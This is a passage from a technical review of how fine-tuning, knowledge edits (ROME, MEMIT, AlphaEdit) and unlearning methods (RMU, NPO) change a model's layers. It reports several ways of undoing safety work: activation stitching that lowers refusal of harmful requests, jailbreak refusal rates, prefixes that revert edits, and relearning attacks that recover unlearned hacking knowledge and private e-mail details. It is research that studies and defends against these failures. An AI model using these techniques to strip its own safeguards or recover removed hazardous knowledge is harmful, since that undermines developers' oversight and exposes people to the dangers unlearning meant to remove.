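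To find the part responsible, Nief and colleagues used a second model that had learned the form of the task but had seen each fact only in the opposite direction. They swapped in the fully trained model's MLPs and the matrices that combine the outputs of its attention heads, only at the last token and in the last quarter of the layers. This recovered most of the fully trained model's performance. For simple facts, then, late layers can add information that is missing from the activations they receive.

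Fine-tuned later layers can't restore the new behaviour from the old model's activations if they need something that the lower layers learned only during fine-tuning. Zhou taught copies of the same model to give identical responses in formats such as JSON. Some copies learned to respond to an ordinary instruction, others to a meaningless code. The late layers' effect depended more on the fine-tuned lower layers with the code than with the instruction, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The base model can already interpret an instruction to write JSON, so the late layers can act on its activations, but it can't interpret an invented code. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) similarly reports that strong later layers didn't make up for a weak early computation.

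### Training the upper layers to recover

If the later layers fail because they were never trained on the old model's activations, training on those activations should help. Sharma and Trivedi tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced its activations at layer 10 with the base model's, over the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer, and trained the model to continue with "Wait, I shouldn't help with this." and a refusal. They used 70 harmful requests, along with harmless ones to limit unnecessary refusals.

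| Refusal rate | Before training | Ordinary refusal training | Training against stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests, ten answer tokens stitched | 54.8% | 60.6% | 95.4% |
| New harmful requests, whole answer stitched | 35.3% | 43.5% | 65.1% |
| Requests disguised with 26 jailbreak techniques, no stitching | 51.0% | 68.5% | 74.6% |

The rise from 54.8% to 95.4% measures refusal of new requests under the same kind of stitch as in training, though it is sometimes described as a gain on unseen jailbreaks. On jailbreaks, training against stitching beat ordinary refusal training by only about six points, which is less than the variation between training runs. The stitching training also made the model less helpful, reducing the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests it answered from 87.6% to 77.1%.

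The second row is the best test of the upper layers because the whole answer is stitched, so the layers above layer 10 had to restore refusal from the base model's activations throughout. Training nearly doubled how often they did so. Recovery is easier in the first row, where the model uses its own lower layers again after ten tokens. But when the whole answer was stitched at layer 19 in Llama-2-7B, training raised the refusal rate only from 1.9% to 3.1%.

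### Surviving computation or obedient layers

There are two main explanations for why so many fine-tuned models return to the old behaviour when given the old model's activations. Sharma and Trivedi favour the view that the inherited layers can still process those activations as they did before fine-tuning. This view is supported by the fact that most hybrids answer fluently and that the activations must come from the same prompt.

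The alternative is that upper layers mostly carry out whatever the stream already contains, which requires them to store no copy of the old behaviour. The shuffled-options test supports this directly for multiple-choice answers, and the swaps in the opposite direction support it for several other behaviours. A base model's upper layers refuse when they receive a refusing model's activations, and a base model answers in German when it receives activations from a German-trained model. Neither base model was trained to do this, although base models already refuse some requests and can write German.

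Most stitching results fit both explanations, because the old model supplies the activations and could also supply the answer. Evidence that the old computation survived has to come from the fine-tuned model alone. Sharma and Trivedi found such evidence for unlearning by computing the direction in which RMU's average activations on dangerous biology questions differ from those on general questions, and removing it. Accuracy on the dangerous questions rose from 31% to 49%, so some of the old computation had survived, but less than the 63% from stitching would suggest.

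A refusal version of the shuffled-options test would use pairs of harmful requests that match token for token except for a word or two, where the base model answers one and refuses the other. The experimenter would give the fine-tuned model one request and stitch in the base model's activations for the other. If the hybrid always made the same decision as the base model had made on that other request, its upper layers would be carrying out a decision made below the stitch.

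## Do knowledge edits replace a fact or suppress it?

A knowledge edit changes far fewer weights than fine-tuning does. Of the two best-known methods, ROME changes part of one MLP and MEMIT changes part of a few neighbouring ones. Both leave all later layers unchanged, so those layers process the effects of the edit with their original weights.

### How ROME writes a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed ROME after tracing where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the embeddings of the subject ("Space Needle"), and then restored single activations from a run without noise. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the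 subject, recovered 8.7 of those points, and middle-layer MLPs seemed to account for most of this recovery. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention heads in higher layers carry it to the end of the prompt.

ROME changes W, the weight matrix that turns an MLP's neuron activations into the vector it adds to the stream. It treats the activations as a key, k, and the output Wk as the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

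1. Average the neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". This gives k.
2. Search for an output v that makes the whole model answer "Paris" when the MLP writes v at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k into v.

The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

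C is a matrix that describes which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, a regularity that *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to find out which layer someone has edited. Multiplying the new W by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. For any other key q, the edit adds

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

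The edit therefore always adds the same vector, scaled by how closely q matches k. The scaling factor is 1 when q equals k and might be 0.1 for a different building. A prompt that makes q match k less closely can weaken the edit without changing any weights.

### How MEMIT spreads a change over several layers

ROME works poorly when repeated many times. After 10,000 ROME edits, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) gave the new answer only 21.0% of the time. With MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, it did so 96.7% of the time.

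MEMIT edits a block of layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, and can insert thousands of facts at once. For each fact, it searches for a target state of the stream at the top of the block. It then works upwards from the lowest layer. With six layers, the first writes a sixth of the gap between the current state and the target, the next writes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the last writes all that is left. In each layer, the weight change is

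ΔW = R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where K holds the keys of all the new facts, R holds the change that each key should produce, and C₀ represents the keys already in use. This is a least-squares compromise between storing the new facts and preserving the old ones.

MEMIT recomputes the activations after updating each layer, because changing one layer alters what the next ones add. Suppose six layers share a gap of 6 and the first writes 1, but later layers in the block cancel 0.3 of it. The remaining gap is 5.3 instead of 5, so the second layer writes 5.3/5 = 1.06 instead of 1. MEMIT thus makes up for any absorption inside the block. The search for the target also accounts for the layers above the block, because it runs the rest of the model and adjusts the target until the model gives the new answer.

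### Why the old answer doesn't come back

These methods change a few layers, but other layers can often recall the same fact. In the Hydra effect, later layers made up for much of what an ablated layer contributed to a factual answer. One might expect them to restore "Seattle" after an edit in the same way.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, propose that the old fact is still in the model but the edit outweighs it. In GPT-2 XL, they found that the MLP edited by ROME added 0.13 to the original answer's logit before the edit and 4.55 to the new answer's logit after it, 35 times as much. Even if later layers cancelled 70% of the new contribution, the remainder would still be about ten times the original one.

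An edit also differs from an ablation by adding a competing signal, so backup components that respond to a missing signal may not activate.

As a result, the edited model gives the new answers unusually high probabilities. GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045 before editing. It gave the new ones 0.87 after ROME and 0.61 after MEMIT. Part of the difference comes from the method, because the search keeps rewarding a higher probability even after the new answer is more likely than the old one. GPT-2 XL was also poor at recalling many of the original facts before editing. In Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding probabilities were only about 0.00002 and 0.0002, too low to show much about which answer the model would give.

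### One mask for thousands of edits

Holmov and colleagues tested whether the old facts survive by training a mask that sets some entries of the edited weight matrix to zero. The training made the old answer more likely than the new one, limited how many weights the mask removed, and kept the model's other predictions close to the original's. They trained a single mask on up to 3,000 edits and tested it on edits of other facts.

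| Method and model | Share of one layer's weights removed | Old answer more likely than new | Top prediction matches original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

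On ten kinds of fact that were absent from its training, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama. Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 7% of the time. A mask with about a tenth of a layer's weights can't contain the answers to facts it was never trained on, so the edited models must still have contained them.

The mask does more than undo the edit, because it deletes whole weights, including what they held before editing. Only 18% of the deleted weights were among those that ROME had changed most. Holmov and colleagues infer that the mask disables a pathway that all edits depend on. When they kept the mask active while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. This confirms that ROME needs those weights, though some of the drop may occur because the layer can no longer produce the output v that the edit requires.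 Repeating the test with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop has this cause.

### How later attention amplifies an edit

The edit acts mainly at the subject's last token, but the model gives its answer at the end of the prompt, so the edit can affect the answer only if later attention heads carry it there. Holmov and colleagues found that these heads contributed much more to the new answer in edited models than to the old answer in the original models. The mask removed this excess, which the researchers call over-attention and consider the mechanism that makes edits work. MLPs above the edited layer behaved much as before.

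This is amplification in the sense that later layers increase the edit's effect on the output. It is clearest in Llama, where the edited layer added little and the gap appeared only at layers 19 to 21. In GPT-2 XL, the edit was already large when it entered the residual stream. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) measured the perturbation at the end of the prompt in three models edited with MEMIT. By the last layer, it was 0.89 to 1.14 times as long as the original model's residual stream. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because two models that give different answers need different final residual streams.

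The term "over-attention" goes slightly beyond the measurements. A head's contribution depends on both how much weight it gives to a token and the signal at that token, so a head that gives the subject the same weight as before will still contribute more if the edit has strengthened the signal there. Holmov and colleagues measured the contributions, which don't separate these two factors. They do cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found excessive attention to edited subjects and treated it as a side effect that damages other facts.

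### Related questions and old answers

Editing a fact in a model often fails to change the other facts it implies. A model that places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, should also place it in France. *ALOE* (2026) summarizes this problem and the opposite one, in which edits disturb other facts about the same subject. Researchers test whether edits reach implied facts with benchmarks such as MQuAKE and RippleEdits, which *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes.

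Suppression would explain these failed inferences. If the edit only outcompetes "Seattle" when the prompt contains "Space Needle", a question that depends on the fact but doesn't name the tower will get the old answer. But the failures are weak evidence for suppression, because replacement would also cause them if the model stores related facts separately. Overwriting the tower's city wouldn't change a separate memory that it stands near Puget Sound.

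Reversion is better evidence, because the edited model gives the old answer with all its edited weights in place. As Holmov and colleagues report, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial prompts can make edited models revert to their original answers. They traced this to the residual stream at the subject's last token in earlier layers and to particular attention heads in later ones. Such a prompt could weaken the edit's write by changing the key, or it could strengthen the heads that carry the old answer. The prompt must not hint at the old answer, because the model could then take the answer from the prompt.

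### Recovering old answers without touching the weights

Baser and colleagues looked for a single prefix that would make edited models revert in general. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, it restored the original model's top prediction in 80% of cases. A prefix made of ordinary text did so in 49%.

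The prefix works at least partly by changing the key. It reduced the total size of the edit's write by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3 8B. The original answer then gained probability through the later layers, at about the same depth as in the unedited model. But the write shrank by similar amounts for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the write isn't enough to recover a fact.

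These results have two limits. First, a match with the original model's top prediction counts as recovery even if that prediction was wrong, and the original models answered only 22–53% of factual questions correctly. Second, the prefix also raised the average accuracy of unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, so it seems to improve recall in general as well as weaken edits. The main result still holds because the answers to 1,000 new questions can't fit in 16 vectors and must come from the model's weights.

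### Five layers that work only together

MEMIT divides each change among several layers. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether the layers' contributions to one side effect of editing simply add up. He made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asked about facts he hadn't edited, each time supplying a document that contradicted what the model remembered. For each fact, he calculated how strongly the model preferred the document's answer to its own.

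In the original model, this preference varied widely from fact to fact. After the MEMIT edits, its standard deviation was only 62% as large, a loss of 0.38. The model had become worse at telling when to trust a document. Anand then applied the saved weight changes to the original model one layer at a time:

| Weight changes applied | Standard deviation relative to original model |
|---|---|
| Any one of the five layers | 0.97 to 1.03 |
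| Any four of the five layers | 0.79 to 0.85 |
| All five layers | 0.62 |

The five separate losses add up to about 0.03, less than a tenth of the joint loss. Leaving out one layer removed about half the effect instead of a fifth. Random changes of the same size in the same layers had almost no effect (0.98), so the size of the weight change doesn't explain the result.

An activation plateau would produce this pattern if each layer's change were too small on its own to move activations off the plateau but all five together were large enough. The pattern could also arise because MEMIT computes each higher layer's update from keys that already include the changes below, so that update may not fit the keys of a model without those changes. Anand's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also concerns unedited facts, so it doesn't show whether the edited answers depend on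 all five layers. Holmov and colleagues' MEMIT results suggest that they might, because masking less than a tenth of the weights in one edited layer reversed most edits.

### Collapse after many edits

The effects of edits also accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeatedly edited models first lose facts gradually, then break down suddenly as the edited weights jump away from their original values. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked one edited matrix in GPT-J through 10,000 MEMIT edits and found that its norm rose from 105 to 20,947. An MLP with such large weights can write vectors much larger than the rest of the residual stream, and normalization then shrinks everything else that later layers need.

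Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to a small part of each matrix. Any matrix can be split into independent components, each of which takes the input along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along another direction. In Llama 3 8B, the components with the largest singular values, together making up 5% of the total, were enough to retain 62.6% of the model's performance on a set of language tasks. Disturbing these dominant components also did the most harm, and they gradually turned away from their original directions over the course of 2,000 MEMIT edits.

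The timing fits only loosely, since performance began to fall quickly after about 1,000 edits, while the sharpest change in the dominant components came after about 1,500. An intervention by Zhang and colleagues gives stronger evidence. Their remedy, REVIVE, removes any part of an update that reads from or writes to the dominant directions, and with it the norm in GPT-J rose only to 163 after 10,000 edits.

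The table shows Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits. The first two columns of figures give the share of edits on the zsRE benchmark for which the model produces the new answer. The last two show how often it still prefers the true answer for similar but unedited subjects. Before any edits, the model does so 89.7% of the time. NSE is a method that edits selected neurons.

| Editing method | Edit success | Edit success with REVIVE | Other facts intact | Other facts intact with REVIVE |
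|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 83.5% | 48.1% | 62.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 90.6% | 93.4% | 52.3% | 60.2% |
| NSE | 45.6% | 94.4% | 86.1% | 65.7% |

REVIVE prevents the collapse, and edited models kept an average of 86% of their performance on general language tasks. But even the protected models get many neighbouring facts wrong, so the edits are still imprecise. NSE alone scores well on those facts partly because many of its edits fail to change anything.

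AlphaEdit instead restricts each update to directions that the keys of existing knowledge don't use. If P is the projection onto those directions and K₀ holds the existing keys, then ΔW·P·K₀ = 0, and the old facts produce the same output as before. In practice, researchers estimate K₀ from a sample of text, so the protection is approximate, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites work showing that the errors build up over many edits. *Moir* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit reduced Qwen3's scores in mathematics and programming to almost zero when the sample came from Wikipedia, but kept them near their original level with a different sample.

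Editing fewer layers also helps. *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to choose which layers to change for each fact. It improved on RLEdit, a strong earlier method, by an average of 8.48% while changing half as many layers per edit.

The usual measures of editing can miss a collapse in the model's general abilities. Anand tested five combinations of model and editing method, with 1,000 edits each. In three of them, the edited model scored at chance level on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, even though the edit success rate was still 100%.

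### What fine-tuning does to an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model after someone has edited it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and training in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026). On the zsRE benchmark, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks reduced edit success by an average of 29% with LoRA and 38% with full fine-tuning, but the drop varied widely. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, full fine-tuning reduced edit success from 99.1% to 98.7% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 10.2% in Llama 2 7B.

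AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's. In Llama 2, LoRA training reduced the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from 93% to 50%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the directions AlphaEdit uses are vulnerable because existing knowledge doesn't depend on them, so fine-tuning can change them without increasing its own error.

To see which layers matter, the researchers fine-tuned only some of Llama 2's layers after editing the model with AlphaEdit. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more likely than the old one.

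| Layers trained afterwards | Success, 100 edits | Success, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% |
| Only the edited layers | 66% | 58% |
| Only the other layers | 72% | 60% |

The last row is the most informative because many edits stopped working even though the edited weights did not change. An edit therefore depends on the layers around it, either because lower layers must supply the right key or because higher layers must carry the signal to the answer.

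Cheng and colleagues also report that training all layers removes fewer edits than training only some, with edit success rates of 98% and 91%, respectively. This is doubtful because their main results give only 48–66% for Llama 2 after the same edits and all-layer training, and the 98% and 91% figures are identical to those listed for GPT-2 XL.

An edit changed the residual stream mostly from the edited layers upwards. Fine-tuning changed it more and at all depths, in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit's, so it doesn't seem to push directly against the edit. But half of the 80 prompts were unrelated to the edited facts, which would make the two changes look less related than they are on prompts about those facts. In a separate comparison of 20 surviving and 20 erased edits per model, the erased edits had changed the stream less to begin with.

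When fine-tuning removes an edit, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. One edit changed the model's answer for where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". This seems to be evidence against the edit having left the original fact intact, but fine-tuning might have damaged that fact too. Fine-tuning an unedited model in the same way would show whether it still answers "Paris".

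### A test for replacement

Reversing an edit can't settle whether it replaced the old fact. A ROME edit changes a single matrix, so anything that cancels the change in that matrix's output restores the original model, which gives the old answer. The mask and the prefix both weaken that change, so it is less surprising that they can reverse the edit. ROME does replace something in a narrow sense, because the edited MLP outputs v for the subject instead of Wk. The dispute is over whether the rest of the model still produces the old answer while the edit is at full strength.

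An experimenter could test this with facts that the original model gets right across several wordings of the question. Before editing, they would ablate the MLPs to be edited by replacing their output with its average over other subjects. If the model still answers correctly, other layers can supply the fact, and the edit would have to override them. If the model no longer answers correctly, those MLPs were a necessary source, and an edit that overwrites their output comes close to replacing the fact.

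The experimenter would then make the edit and measure how much each later component adds to the logits of several wrong answers. If the edit places the Space Needle in Paris, these would include "Seattle" and cities that were never correct, such as "Denver" and "Boston". Later components should still add more to the logit of "Seattle" than to that of "Denver" if the edit only suppresses the old fact, but not if it replaces it. Logits are better than probabilities for this test because making "Paris" more likely lowers the probability of every other city.

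Holmov and colleagues' finding that later MLPs treat the old answer much as before supports suppression, but they didn't compare the old answer with other wrong answers. A further check would be to teach one copy of a model an invented fact and then edit it, and to make the same edit in a second copy that never learned the fact. If a prefix trained on other edits recovers the invented answer only from the first copy, the knowledge must have survived the edit.

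## Does unlearning remove knowledge or block it on the way to the output?

Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private email addresses or instructions for making weapons, while keeping everything else. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on the unwanted texts. Retraining without those texts usually costs too much, so developers modify the existing model instead.

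After unlearning, a model may stop giving an answer because its weights no longer contain the knowledge, or because something in the later layers blocks an answer that the lower layers still compute. The same uncertainty applies to edited facts, but editing has to make the model give a new answer, whereas unlearning only has to stop it from giving the old one.

### What each kind of method does to the residual stream

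Output-loss methods train on the text that the model produces. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training, so that each step makes the unwanted text less likely. Nothing limits how far this can go, and it tends to wreck the model, so a variant called GradDiff adds ordinary training on text that the model should keep. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, uses a loss that levels off:

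loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(p/p₀))

Here p is the current model's probability of giving the unwanted text, p₀ is the original model's probability, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once p is far below p₀, the loss is close to zero and further training changes little. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know".

Such a loss doesn't specify which layers should change, and changing the last few may be enough. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.2-3B before and after unlearning using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange their activations and equals 1 for identical arrangements. With NPO, the similarity stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28, where it fell sharply, so most layers receive nearly the same stream as before. Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that unlearning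 by fine-tuning changes how strongly MLP neurons in the final layers respond, but not the vectors those neurons write (cited in Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*).

Representation methods train on the residual stream itself. The best known is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. It picks a layer, a random direction u and a length c, and minimizes

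|h − c·u|² on unwanted text + α · |h − h₀|² on other text

where h is the stream at that layer, h₀ is the original model's stream and α is a constant. Only the chosen layer and the two below it change. All higher layers keep their weights. They receive a nearly normal stream on most text, and a stream pushed towards a meaningless vector on unwanted text.

Normalization can make this push more effective. Suppose the old content of the stream has length 10 and training adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to it. The stream is now about 32 long, so after normalization the old content reaches the next component at about a third of its former strength. The old content is still present, which would fit the earlier finding that removing RMU's average shift restores part of the lost accuracy.

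Layer-selective methods first choose which layers to change. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) trains the layers whose gradient on the unwanted text is largest relative to their gradient on the text to keep. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the noise-and-restore method behind ROME to find the MLPs that matter most for recall, then trains only their output matrices so that the residual stream in later layers moves away from its original state.

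If the method selects layers low in the model, the layers above them receive a disturbed residual stream, as they do with RMU. If it selects layers near the top, most of the model runs as before, and the residual stream may contain the unwanted answer until the last few layers.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo's Unlearning Depth Score measures how much of the unwanted knowledge is still in the stream. It involves three models. The full model has learned facts about a set of invented authors, the retrained model has learned the same facts except for those about a tenth of the authors, and the unlearned model is a full model after unlearning. The test has four steps:

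1. Run the full model on a question and its correct answer, and record the log-probability of each token in the key phrase of the answer, such as "Seoul, South Korea".
2. Run the retrained model on the same text. Copy its residual stream at one layer into the full model, only at the positions that predict the key phrase, and let the full model's remaining layers finish. Record the average fall in log-probability, D_ret. Repeat for every layer.
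3. Do the same with the unlearned model's stream, which gives D_unl.
4. Leave out layers where D_ret is 0.05 or less, limit each D_unl to the range from 0 to D_ret, and compute

score = (sum of D_unl over layers) / (sum of D_ret over layers)

The full model receives activations from the unlearned model. A score of 0 means the full model can finish the answer from these activations as well as from its own. A score of 1 means they are no more useful than activations from a model that never learned the fact.

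The score passes some basic checks. In a model with 1 billion parameters, training on half of the unwanted facts gave a score of 0.50. Lee, Kim and Jo also compared 30 models trained with the facts and 30 trained without them. If we pick one model from each group at random, the one without the facts has the higher score 97% of the time. A score of 0.77 best separated the two groups.

They then scored 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, made with eight methods. The table gives one version per method, chosen for its results on other measures.

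| Method | What it trains the model to do | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitate its own output with the right token's logit lowered | 0.87 |
| AltPO | Prefer an invented alternative answer | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | Avoid the old answer, with an adjustment for length | 0.74 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the old answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | Move the stream towards a random vector | 0.67 |
| NPO | Avoid the old answer | 0.62 |
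| GradDiff | Raise the loss on unwanted text and lower it on other text | 0.52 |
| IdkNLL | Write "I don't know" | 0.25 |

Only two methods are above the dividing line, and UNDIAL's place there is doubtful. In tests that use a model's probabilities to guess which texts it was trained on, UNDIAL still differed greatly from the retrained model. The ranking also depends on the settings. A higher learning rate raised NPO's score by 0.20, which would put it level with AltPO. RMU can't score well at every layer because the layers below the ones it trains are identical to the full model's and so contribute zero.

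Even within one model, the score varies with the kind of question. In a model trained with IdkNLL, yes-or-no questions scored 0.62, while questions with other answers, such as names and book titles, scored between 0.03 and 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so for names the training changes little except the output.

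### Why one number can't separate removal from blocking

Despite its name, the score doesn't directly show how deep the unlearning goes, because it averages over layers. In this invented example, both unlearned models score 1.8/3.0 = 0.6:

| Layer | D_ret | D_unl, model A | D_unl, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Last | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Model A has lost part of the knowledge at every depth. Model B computes the answer almost normally, then blocks it completely at the end. At the last layer, no later layers can finish computing the answer, so the test measures little more than the unlearned model's own output. That layer can also have the largest weight in the average, so the figures for separate layers are better evidence than the average.

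Lee, Kim and Jo give such figures for one question, whose answer is that an author writes historical fiction. They compare their patching test with the logit lens, which reads each layer's stream through the unembedding. Under the logit lens, an IdkDPO model appeared to have lost the fact completely between layers 7 and 13. In the patching test, at most 23% was lost at those layers, so the full model's later layers could still use a stream that the unembedding couldn't read.

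But the blocking wasn't successful. At the last layer, the share lost was only 25%, and the log-probability had fallen by 0.44, so the unlearned model still gave each token of the answer about 65% of its former probability, at least when the prompt included the earlier words of the answer.

### Whether the donor can carry the answer in

In the stitching experiments, the original model supplied the activations, and the shuffled-options control showed that those activations already contained the answer. Here the unlearned model supplies them, so if they contain the answer, the unlearned model must have computed it, which is what the test is meant to detect. The objection to the stitching experiments therefore doesn't apply here in its original form.

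Another objection is that the receiving model knows the fact and could supply the answer itself. The researchers leave its activations on the question unchanged, so its attention heads above the patch could retrieve the answer from them. Patching in the retrained model's stream controls for this. If the receiving model can supply the answer by itself, it can do so with either donor, so D_ret is close to zero and the layer is left out of the score.

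A scrambled residual stream can lower the answer's probability as much as one that lacks the fact. Because the score is capped at 1, it doesn't distinguish these two cases. This limitation matters most for RMU.

The patch also covers only the positions that predict the answer. Suppose the unlearned model still retrieves a fact at the subject's tokens, but its attention heads no longer carry that fact to the end of the prompt. The fact would never reach the patched positions, and the method would score it as erased. Patching the subject's tokens as well would test for this.

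### Early changes that fade

The retrained model gives a standard for each layer, but it doesn't show how one layer's change affects the next. Chen and colleagues came closer to showing this. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on e-mails from the energy company Enron, then tried to make it forget the e-mail addresses and other private details. Their method moves the stream at every layer, from a chosen starting point to the output, towards that of the base model, which had not had this training.

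When unlearning started at layer 16, the residual stream first moved away from that of the model containing the private details, then drifted back towards it in later layers. A further round of fine-tuning recovered about 48% of these details. When unlearning started at layer 20, the change lasted to the output, and fine-tuning recovered 30–34%.

The drift looks like absorption, but the experiment doesn't rule out another cause. The later layers were trained at the same time, so their new writes could have moved the residual stream back without any response to the earlier change. CKA is also a weak measure here. Lee, Kim and Jo found that it was poor at distinguishing models trained with and without the unwanted facts, since a model can rearrange its activations without losing knowledge. Starting at layer 24 led to 48–49% recovery, about as much as starting at layer 16, so drift can't be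 the only reason for high recovery. Chen and colleagues attribute the layer 24 result to private details that survive in the layers below.

Ranjan and colleagues varied which layers of Llama-3.2-1B their method could change, and their results seem to support absorption too. Their two scores run from 0 to 10 and measure how closely the model's answers match the reference text.

| Layers changed | Unwanted content remaining | Performance on content to keep |
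|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| Layers 1 to 4 | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| One late layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Four middle and late layers | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Chosen and expanded automatically | 1.24 | 2.90 |

Changing only the early layers removed little of the unwanted content and did the most damage to everything else. (The exact figures need some caution, because the paper gives identical scores for the unmodified Llama model on four different datasets.)

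The loss of content the model was meant to keep shows that the early changes did reach the output, but in the wrong form. If later layers had cancelled those changes, that content should have survived as well. Early layers handle features used in nearly all text, so it may be impossible to change them in a way that affects only the unwanted facts.

The earlier results for RMU in Zephyr-7B and for math training in the lowest layers of Llama 3 8B show that changes to early layers can also persist through later ones.

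### Bringing knowledge back with a little training

A common test of unlearning is to fine-tune the model briefly and see whether the knowledge returns. Researchers call this a relearning attack. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 50 examples, for three to ten passes, and asked for the private details before and after:

| Model | Details revealed before fine-tuning | Details revealed after fine-tuning |
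|---|---|---|
| Trained on the e-mails | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| Retrained without the e-mails | 0.02% | 13.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 56.8% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 18.3% |

In the second column, gradient ascent and NPO are close to the model that had unlearned nothing, although they look almost perfect in the first. Fine-tuning does more than undo unlearning, since it also quadrupled the share that the original model revealed (first row), probably by teaching the model to respond to this form of question.

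The retrained model sets a floor of 13%, perhaps because some addresses are easy to guess from a name. RMU comes close to that floor, but it also badly damages the model, whose score on questions about news fell from 27.4 to 8.4. A model this damaged may be slow to relearn anything.

Another problem is that fine-tuning can teach a model the answers it is then tested on. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by splitting the unwanted facts into two groups, chosen so that learning the facts in one helps as little as possible with inferring those in the other. The model unlearns all the facts, then trains on 80% of them and is tested on the other 20%. If accuracy on the test facts rises by more than a general improvement at answering such questions would explain, the model must have kept those facts in some form.

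On multiple-choice questions about hacking, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6%. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, near the 25% expected from guessing. After training on the other facts, the model scored 54.6%, regaining about 90% of the lost accuracy.

### Why some changes are easier to undo

Xiao and colleagues looked for an explanation in the directions along which unlearning moves activations. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The first few directions are the dominant components, and the many others are the minor components.

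Unlearning mostly moved activations along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there, but much less of it along the minor ones. From a simplified, linear model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive the share of the change along a component that relearning should reverse:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If c·σ²·T is 3 for a dominant component, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is 0.03 and relearning reverses only 3%. Dominant components are common to many examples, so training on some facts also moves the activations for others back. Minor components differ more from fact to fact.

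Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the dominant components before it computes the unlearning loss. They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains each MLP to produce an output orthogonal to its original one. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier method that filters dominant components out of the gradient.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
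|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
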